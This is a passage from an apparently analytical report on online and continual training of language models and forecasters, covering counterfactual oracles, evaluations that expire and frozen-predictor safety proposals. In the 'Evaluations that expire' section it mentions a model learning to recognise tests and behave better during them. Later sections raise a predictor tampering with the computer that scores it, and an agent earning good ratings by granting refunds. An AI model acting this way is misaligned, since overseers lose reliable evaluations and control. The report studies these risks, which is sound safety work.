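Two systems from 2026 show how online training of language models might work, although neither is in commercial use. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, start from a practical problem, which is that most real users give comments and error messages instead of numerical rewards. Their method repeats these steps:

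1. The model works on tasks, and the developer records what it did and what happened.
2. The model reads the records and writes down general lessons.
3. A frozen copy of the model answers with the lessons in its prompt, and training moves the model towards those answers when it has no lessons in front of it.
4. The developer releases the new version and starts again.

The main tests used two text games in which small models had to work out the rules by playing. Pass rates rose over successive rounds, and in one game the model's responses had shrunk to about 70% of their original length by the third round. However, the rules never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can keep up with drift.

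*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) used a task that changes over time. An 8-billion-parameter model had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, and the attacker adapted as the defender improved. This is self-caused drift, because the defender's behaviour changed the later cases. The defender went through 100 scenarios in five batches of 20, updating a small add-on to its weights as it went.

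| Method | Final success rate | Success on batches not yet seen | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| Weight updates, simplest method | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| Weight updates, best method | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

Forgetting here means how far success on an earlier batch had fallen from its best level by the end. Training the weights clearly beat putting examples in the prompt. Whether training also reduced forgetting depends on the method, because the simplest one led to about as much forgetting as prompting did. The test measured forgetting only within the same task, so the model could have lost unrelated abilities undetected.

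Keeping each interaction for reuse over 25 updates worked better than discarding it after one or five, but training with the simplest method collapsed when the limit was 50.

Developers can also learn from users without training live. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* trains models on stored real conversations, using people's follow-up messages as feedback. This is batch retraining, meant to suit individual users better.

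### Forgetting and feedback that comes too late

Forgetting is more dangerous for a general assistant than the CLaaS test suggests. A post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's safety training is in the same weights as everything else, so learning from users could gradually overwrite it. In the post's example, a coding assistant refuses some requests, and the users who push back are often honest professionals. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it learns that giving in usually works, and its refusals weaken without any attack. The post presents this scenario without measurements, but the simulated customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds for good ratings went wrong in a similar way.

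Slow feedback rules out online training in many fields. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but if a hospital updated the suicide-risk models described earlier, even every five hours, it would still be training them on last year's patients. Jackson and colleagues expect even their own feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. Some settings provide almost no feedback. Behdin and colleagues compare a robot vacuum cleaner in a factory, where engineers can measure everything it does, with the same machine in a home, where nobody reports most of its mistakes. They accept that a model with no reward signal has nothing to learn from.

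### Evaluations that expire

When a model's weights are fixed, users get the version that was tested for safety until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that with continual learning, the test results go out of date while the model is in use. The model might pick up dangerous knowledge from legitimate experts, become less likely to refuse, or learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully during them. Testing continuously doesn't fully solve this, because a model that also learns from the tests may get better at passing them without becoming safer.

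How serious this is depends on how long the tests take. Cursor fits its tests into a five-hour cycle. But if outside experts needed three weeks to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer on the same cycle would release about 100 versions in that time.

The post suggests several remedies, including limits on how far a model may move from the tested version, logs of what it has learned, and keeping safety behaviour in a part of the model that doesn't change. It acknowledges that none is fully developed. Developers of forecasting models can already apply a simple version of the first by running the tested version on the same questions and stopping updates when the two sets of forecasts differ by more than a fixed amount.

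Behdin and colleagues reply to such worries that a frozen system isn't safe either, because it gets worse or needs people to step in. This is a good argument against never updating, but a weaker one against batch retraining, which leaves people time to test each new version.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US law allows medical devices to change after approval if the manufacturer describes the changes in advance. Congress added this option, the predetermined change control plan, in December 2022, and manufacturers can already use it. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts:

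- a description of the planned changes, including whether they will be automatic or manual
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, which makes batch retraining much easier. The plan can in principle cover automatic updates too, but each update still has to pass the protocol's tests, which may need outcomes that take months to arrive. A manufacturer whose warnings change what happens to patients would probably have to add its own check for that effect, such as one of the staged or threshold designs described earlier.

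Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. Like the American plans, Article 43(4) lets developers make changes they specified at the first assessment without going through a new one.

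These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

It isn't clear how far Article 15(4) applies to the problems described in this report. It refers to biased outputs, but a credit model that has reached a stable point could look unbiased in its own records. A bank that rebuilds its model every January might also argue that the model doesn't keep learning after release, even though the same feedback reaches each new version.

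### How much of the movement is due to drift

| System | How often it updates | Main reason given | Likely role of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's recommendation models | Every minute or so for some weights | New videos and changing interests | Large |
| Lyft's driver matching | As matches finish | Each match changes where drivers are | Large, and mostly self-caused |
| Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Fewer unwanted suggestions | Probably small |
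| Composer | About every 5 hours | Users are hard to simulate | Probably small |
| Trajectory's customers | Not stated | Skill at particular jobs | Probably small |

Drift explains the move to online training much better in recommendations and ride matching than in language models. Behdin and colleagues consider the dominant challenge at Cursor to be unfamiliar situations, which aren't quite the same as drift. With 400 million requests a day, Cursor's Tab would encounter unfamiliar code even if programming never changed.

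Personalisation is mostly a plan so far. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Interconnects argues that the largest developers have little reason to personalise models further, because serving a few models to many people is cheaper. It also argues that this would be undesirable, because a capable model that learns from each user's private conversations resembles a recommendation feed with much more power over its audience. The article suggests letting a frozen model look up past conversations instead.

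Cost can be a reason for or against online training. Behdin and colleagues treat expensive periodic retraining as a reason to learn continually, but Cursor's approach needs a training system that runs all day, fast release tools and enough users to supply billions of tokens per cycle. Few forecasting services get nearly that much feedback.

Cursor could measure the role of drift by keeping an old version of Tab and running it alongside the updated version, without showing either one's suggestions, on code from the month the old version was frozen and on new code. If the updated version were 6 points more accurate on the new code and 5 points more accurate on the old code, about 1 point of its gain on new code would come from keeping up with change and the other 5 from general skill. A model that trains on live responses is about equally exposed to its own effects on users whether the goal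 is to become more skilful or to stay current.

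## Whether proposals for frozen predictors survive the demand for current predictions

Several proposals for making powerful AI safe rely on a predictor that answers questions and never learns from the effects of its answers. Training it on recent outcomes to keep it accurate could break that condition. The severity of the conflict depends on what each proposal needs to stay fixed, and often the weights don't need to.

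### What each proposal needs to stay fixed

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. Such a system could still raise its score by giving answers that change events. Their "counterfactual oracle" therefore earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads:

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next quarter.
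2. The oracle answers, and a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone.
3. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
4. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its run ends, and only then do people read the answer.

An oracle trained on withheld forecasts scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Its weights can change every day, provided that every outcome used for training comes from a case where the answer was hidden.

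Hubinger and colleagues' proposal requires more to stay fixed. They treat a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" will show, where the cameras are whatever process collected its training text. The model should train on historical text that its own forecasts never influenced, and its concept of which cameras it is predicting should stay fixed. Each new batch of web text threatens the first condition, because it contains people's reactions to earlier versions of the model. Under one of their stricter safeguards, the developer asks only about the period between the model's last training data and its construction, when its forecasts couldn't yet have affected anything. That rules out questions about next month, however recent the training data.

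Eric Drexler's proposal separates learning from use. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he described advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent, and distinguished the ability to learn anything from the ability to do everything. A later update to *Reframing Superintelligence* adds that language models can learn without acting, and that software has always been able to act without learning. A deployed service can therefore stay frozen while a separate development process builds its successor. But if that process learns from the outcomes of published forecasts, those forecasts can still influence the data used to train the successor.

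*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains events and estimates probabilities but doesn't pursue goals. Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The system's world model generates theories that could explain the data and weighs them by probability. Its inference machine, a neural network trained on examples generated from the world model, answers questions. The training objective must not depend on how the system's answers affect the real world. Users can ask for forecasts about an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect. A second copy of the system could check whether publishing a forecast would, for example, sway an election, and block it if so.

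| Proposal | What has to stay fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Training outcomes come only from hidden answers | The weights, as often as the developer likes |
| Conditioning predictive models | Training data free of the model's own influence, and a fixed idea of what it predicts | The prompt, and the weights if the new data are clean |
| Drexler's services | The weights of each version while people use it | The next version |
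| Scientist AI | A training objective that ignores the system's effects on the world | The data and the computing power |

### The competition argument

One objection to all four proposals is that developers who adopt them will lose to developers who don't. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons. He uses "tool AIs" for systems that only compute answers for people to act on, and "agent AIs" for systems that act themselves and learn from the results.

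Branwen's first reason is economic. People want results more than they want forecasts, and a person who approves every step slows the system down. If human checks take half the time of each decision in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. He also cites YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video someone would watch to reinforcement learning.

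The second reason is that agents should also be better than tools at predicting. An agent can use its methods for choosing actions to choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. It can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough data it should do at least as well as the tool.

Most of the second argument doesn't require a forecaster to influence events. Branwen sorts the useful choices by where they occur: inside a computation, during training, in the selection of data, in the design of the network, or in interaction with the environment. Only choices of the last kind change events. A forecaster can decide what to read, how long to think and which old cases to study while all its forecasts stay hidden. FutureWorld's models learned which searches to run in roughly that way. A forecaster that trains only on hidden forecasts gives up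 experiments on its readers, such as publishing different numbers to see how they react. Like the random changes described earlier, these experiments make the published forecasts less accurate.

The economic argument favours systems that act, and a system can act with frozen weights. The argument is strongest where the forecast is also the action, as on a video site that shows people whatever it predicts they will watch. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying a book on AI risk, attributes the move towards agents to business sense and user demand. The largest language-model developers have followed that demand while apparently still releasing models with fixed weights. The growth of agents is therefore weak evidence that online training will become standard.

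Competition is probably a bigger problem where forecasts strongly affect events. In the shop example, training on withheld forecasts achieved a smaller share of the possible gain in score when people reacted more strongly. Customers who compare services by their live scores will therefore see the largest gap between them where influence does the most harm. They can avoid rewarding influence by comparing services on withheld forecasts. A health ministry might do this, but advertisers who pay for clicks have little reason to.

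### Fixed weights with fresh inputs

The argument for keeping the weights frozen is that most of what goes out of date is facts, which a developer can supply through search or a data feed. In *ForecastGym*, search helped far more than a newer model did. All four proposals allow developers to supply new facts this way to some extent. Keeping the weights frozen also preserves whatever safety testing the model passed.

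A frozen predictor with fresh inputs loses accuracy only when the link between evidence and outcome changes. That loss was small in the invented January-to-July example, but it can be much larger in advertising, where a frozen model fell behind despite fresh inputs. Fresh inputs can also bring back the predictor's own influence if they include the outcomes of published forecasts.

A Scientist AI would need fresh observations as much as any other predictor. Bengio and colleagues claim that its inference machine can keep improving with more computing power and isn't limited by the amount of data, which is plausible because the world model can generate as many examples as the inference machine needs. Their example is physics, where a few well-chosen experiments could in principle establish short equations, and the hard part is working out what follows from them. But the laws of physics don't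 drift, and more computing on last year's records won't reveal that ports became congested this spring.

The predictor's observations would include the effects of its own published forecasts. A world model that represents causes could, in principle, distinguish shortages caused by warnings from those caused by late deliveries. But the developer would still need to withhold or vary some forecasts to collect records that separate the two causes.

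Hubinger and colleagues describe a different problem with fresh inputs. A predictor trained on old text has to treat a story dated after its training data as real. They found that an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 period often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had classified the same articles with earlier dates as authentic. They suggest training on text in date order, or labelling each text with its date and source. The problem is probably smaller now, since all eight recent models in one test described earlier forecast better with search.

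Other forecasters are a harder problem, because even a model that ignores its own forecast may predict a world in which other AI systems try to anticipate it and people act on what they publish. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI systems. As AI forecasts become more common in news and markets, that world becomes less like the real one, so a forecast about it becomes less useful to someone who wants to know next month's interest rate.

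A developer who freezes a predictor's weights while a rival keeps training loses accuracy to the extent that the links between inputs and outcomes change. This loss may be small enough to accept, and the developer can measure it with a backtest.

### Training on outcomes the predictor did not touch

If the weights do need updating, the developer can train on withheld forecasts, as the counterfactual oracle does.

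Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the counterfactual oracle in ordinary machine-learning terms. The oracle learns from correct answers it has no influence over, training never stops, and a random draw picks the training cases. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which sets out Paul Christiano's version of the idea, stresses that the draw comes after the predictor has responded, so the predictor can't treat training cases differently from the rest. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* describes the same split, in which no person sees the oracle's answers in training cases and the oracle doesn't learn from the cases where people do see them.

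Dai argues that a predictor trained this way can eventually adjust to any change in the world, but that with current methods it might perform very badly, or even dangerously, while adjusting.

Training on withheld forecasts may be safer than freezing the model in one respect. Hubinger and colleagues point out that historical data contain no cases where the model's own forecast changed the outcome, or could have changed it but didn't. A model trained only on such data could learn to forecast either what will happen once people read the answer or what would happen if they didn't. Both fit the data equally well, so its developer wouldn't know which it had learned. Withheld forecasts from normal use supply the missing cases. In the shop example, a model that answers 56% to allow for stockpiling will be wrong on those cases, where the rate is 45%, and training will correct it.

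#### The accuracy given up

This approach leaves less training data, and its forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast was hidden. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. They trained a small neural network only on the hidden cases. Its error fell to zero on hidden cases but not on published ones.

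Under the formula, the published profits end up 30% above the trained forecasts. For the company in the example, a forecast that allowed for its own effect would be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

#### The questions it can't serve

A hidden answer is useful for training only if somebody can still measure what happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns to answer well only if doctors still test the treatment when its answer is hidden. So this approach suits questions about events that will happen anyway better than questions about whether to do something.

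Users may also not accept a missing answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect them to ask the same question again in different words. If they get an answer the second time, that answer can influence the outcome, so hiding the first one no longer prevents influence. The developer should therefore withhold answers on whole topics for a period, which is more noticeable and annoying to users.

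*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so users would always get an answer. But the developer would have no real cases of hidden answers with which to check whether that model correctly predicts what happens when nobody reads the answer.

#### When there are rival forecasters

A developer that withholds its forecast removes only its own influence. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts on the assumption that nobody will read its answer but that people will read the other's. The only stable answers then take readers' reactions into account, which hiding the answers was meant to avoid.

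The shop example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that several services share the readers equally, so that together they still add 0.2 points to the shortage rate for each point of forecast. Each service withholds forecasts at random and trains only on those cases, while the others go on publishing. With n services, each settles at

p = 0.45 + 0.2 × (n − 1)/n × p

| Number of services | Forecast each one settles at |
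|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 53.6% |
| 10 | 54.9% |
| Very many | 56.25% |

If ten services all train carefully, they get nearly the same forecast as they would by retraining on published outcomes. A comment under Dai's post suggests fixing this by having all the services use the same random draw, so that they withhold their forecasts in the same cases. This would bring the forecast back to 45%. But it requires competitors to agree, and a journalist or a well-known trader could still publish a forecast.

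If one of two services trains on published outcomes instead, it settles at 55.6%, which matches the actual shortage rate. The careful service settles at 50.6%, and its Brier score is worse by 0.0026, the square of the 5-point gap. Most customers wouldn't notice a difference that small. If people react twice as strongly, the gap is about 12 points and the difference in Brier scores is 0.014, which could determine who wins a contract. The careful service can remove the difference by measuring the effect of publication and adding it to its public forecast.

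#### Whether a capable predictor could get around it

A very capable predictor might work out how self-fulfilling forecasts operate without being rewarded for one. Hidden training cases give it no reason to use that knowledge, but they can't guarantee that it never will. A commenter on Dai's post also objects that a real computer calculates the score, so a predictor could try to tamper with it. Dai replies that tampering seems much less likely if the system just stores the answer and later compares it with the outcome by a fixed formula. He accepts that this answer is incomplete, because a predictor could also try to change the outcome.

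These worries concern systems far more capable than a shortage forecaster. A more immediate worry is that published forecasts can make later withheld cases easier to predict. For example, if constant warnings lead shoppers to keep their cupboards full all year, demand may become steadier for every product. Ordinary training on withheld cases does not reward this effect, but choosing between versions of the forecaster by their scores on withheld cases could. Krueger and colleagues found the same difference between ordinary training and selection.

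### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each way people might respond, can use every outcome without withholding anything. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses Covid-19 as an example. Suppose that officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and that distancing always prevents one. Any forecast that gives only one probability is then wrong, because a high number prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions.

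The paper proves that a correct forecast of this kind is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the stated condition, such as sales after a shortage warning, and the condition and outcome share no hidden cause. Suppose that people living near a port see ships queuing and stock up early. Before the service launches, high sales are partly a sign of congestion, which empties shelves by itself. After the launch, high sales often follow a warning, so they are weaker evidence of congestion. The forecast has changed the chance of a shortage given high sales, and retraining will pick up the change.

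If the conditions hold, the forecaster loses little accuracy on the question it answers. Its conditional forecasts should also be less affected by rival services. If a rival's warnings affect shortages only through sales, the chance of a shortage at a given level of sales stays the same whatever the rival publishes. But conditional forecasts can't serve readers who need one number, such as a shopkeeper deciding how much to order today, unless somebody also forecasts how customers will respond.

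Ordinary scores still don't reward correct conditional forecasts, so the developer has to use one of the paper's special scores or keep the forecaster from learning across conditions.

### Christiano's case for online training

Christiano makes the opposite argument, that continued training makes a system safer. In *Low stakes alignment* he considers situations where no small number of decisions matters much. A model facing new conditions may behave badly for a while, but if its developer keeps training it on the new cases, it will adapt before the mistakes add up. A frozen model would go on making the same mistakes. He states the goal as keeping the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, to roughly

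ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from one, and T is the total number of decisions. The worst possible loss is ρ × T, so the limit is k/√T times that loss. If a service makes one forecast a day and learns the outcome the next day, k is 1, and after a year the limit is about 5% of the worst possible loss. If the outcome takes a year to arrive, k is 365, and the limit is no lower than the worst possible loss until T exceeds 365², which takes 365 years.

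This calculation leaves out constants, and real losses may be far below the limit. The guarantee also covers only convex loss functions, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. Even so, the calculation shows how much the argument depends on fast feedback. The guarantee allows little loss of accuracy from drift when outcomes arrive quickly, but it is almost uninformative for forecasts that take years to resolve. Christiano accepts that some decisions depend on facts that stay unknown for years, and suggests aiming for good expected performance there instead.

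The argument also assumes that the training objective is right. Christiano's objective is the value of a decision, including all its consequences. A forecaster trained on published outcomes has a much narrower objective, accuracy, which it can improve by making events more predictable. More frequent training would then optimize the wrong objective faster. Christiano himself warns that a situation can get worse through a thousand small steps that people don't understand, even when no single step matters much. A forecast that slightly increases stockpiling every week would be an example.

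The strongest version of his argument therefore adds withheld forecasts, as in Dai's account, where the oracle learns continually but only from hidden answers. This slows adaptation because the developer has fewer cases to learn from.

Rivals are a bigger problem for this argument than for the others because it assumes that no AI system in the world can quickly corrupt the training process or take resources from people. One careless developer with a powerful enough system could make that assumption false for everyone, however well the others train theirs.

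### Slow, rare and high-stakes forecasts

Some of the most important forecasts produce few outcomes to learn from. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster doubles from 2% to 4%. By the sample-size formula used for published and withheld forecasts, telling these rates apart takes about 1,140 yearly observations at each rate. A forecaster who makes one such forecast a year can't detect the change from outcomes. If the disaster is a bank failure and the forecaster follows 100 similar banks, collecting enough observations takes more than eleven years at each rate, and longer because bank failures tend to cluster.

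Online training would therefore help little here, as would batch retraining on the same outcomes. That weakens the competition argument, because a rival that trains on every outcome would learn hardly anything more. Freezing the predictor should do little harm, apart from leaving it without some facts, which the developer can supply.

A rival could still gain by training on fast questions and carrying the skill over to slow ones. This is plausible, because Ye, Zhang and colleagues found that skill at turning evidence into probabilities lasts for at least a few months. But a careful developer can train the same skill on replayed events, or on fast questions whose forecasts are withheld, then freeze the weights before using the model on slow questions. It isn't clear how well the skill transfers. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model trained to predict short intervals could predict repeatedly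 to look further ahead, but they are less sure that it would learn to make long-range forecasts directly. A rival that trains on published fast questions might also carry over a habit of favouring forecasts that come true because people read them.

Withholding is hardest to justify for these forecasts. A health agency can't hide an epidemic warning to collect a training case, and a single hidden case would teach the model very little. A conditional forecast is more suitable. For the failing bank, a forecaster could give one probability of failure if depositors stay calm and another if they withdraw their money. The regulator could then see how a panic would affect the bank without the forecaster predicting one. But only one of those conditions will occur, so the other probability can't be scored.

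High-stakes forecasts with many cases, such as suicide risk, are in between. A hospital has thousands of outcomes but can't withhold warnings from doctors. It could forecast each patient's risk with and without a follow-up call. If staff call every patient above a certain risk, the records contain no high-risk patients who weren't called, so the forecast without a call for those patients will rest on patients with lower scores. The hospital can check that forecast only near the cutoff, with the threshold comparison described earlier.

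Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system estimating the chance that an action will cause harm should also estimate how far off that figure might be, and that the developer should block actions more readily when the range is wide. For example, with a limit of 1%, the developer would block an action whose estimated risk is 0.5% but could be as high as 3%. This doesn't require data on new outcomes. But the range mainly covers errors from limited computing power, which they say more computing can reduce. It may miss errors caused by changes in the world since the training data ended, so a developer should widen the range as the model ages. With so few outcomes to check against, the developer would have to guess how much to widen it.

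Forecasters can also predict less far ahead. Some Covid-19 forecasters predicted only a brief period ahead, because new public-health measures were unlikely to affect the numbers that soon. A short horizon reduces the forecast's influence on what happens, and the results arrive soon enough to train on. But short-range forecasts don't help a government decide whether to build a hospital that will take five years.
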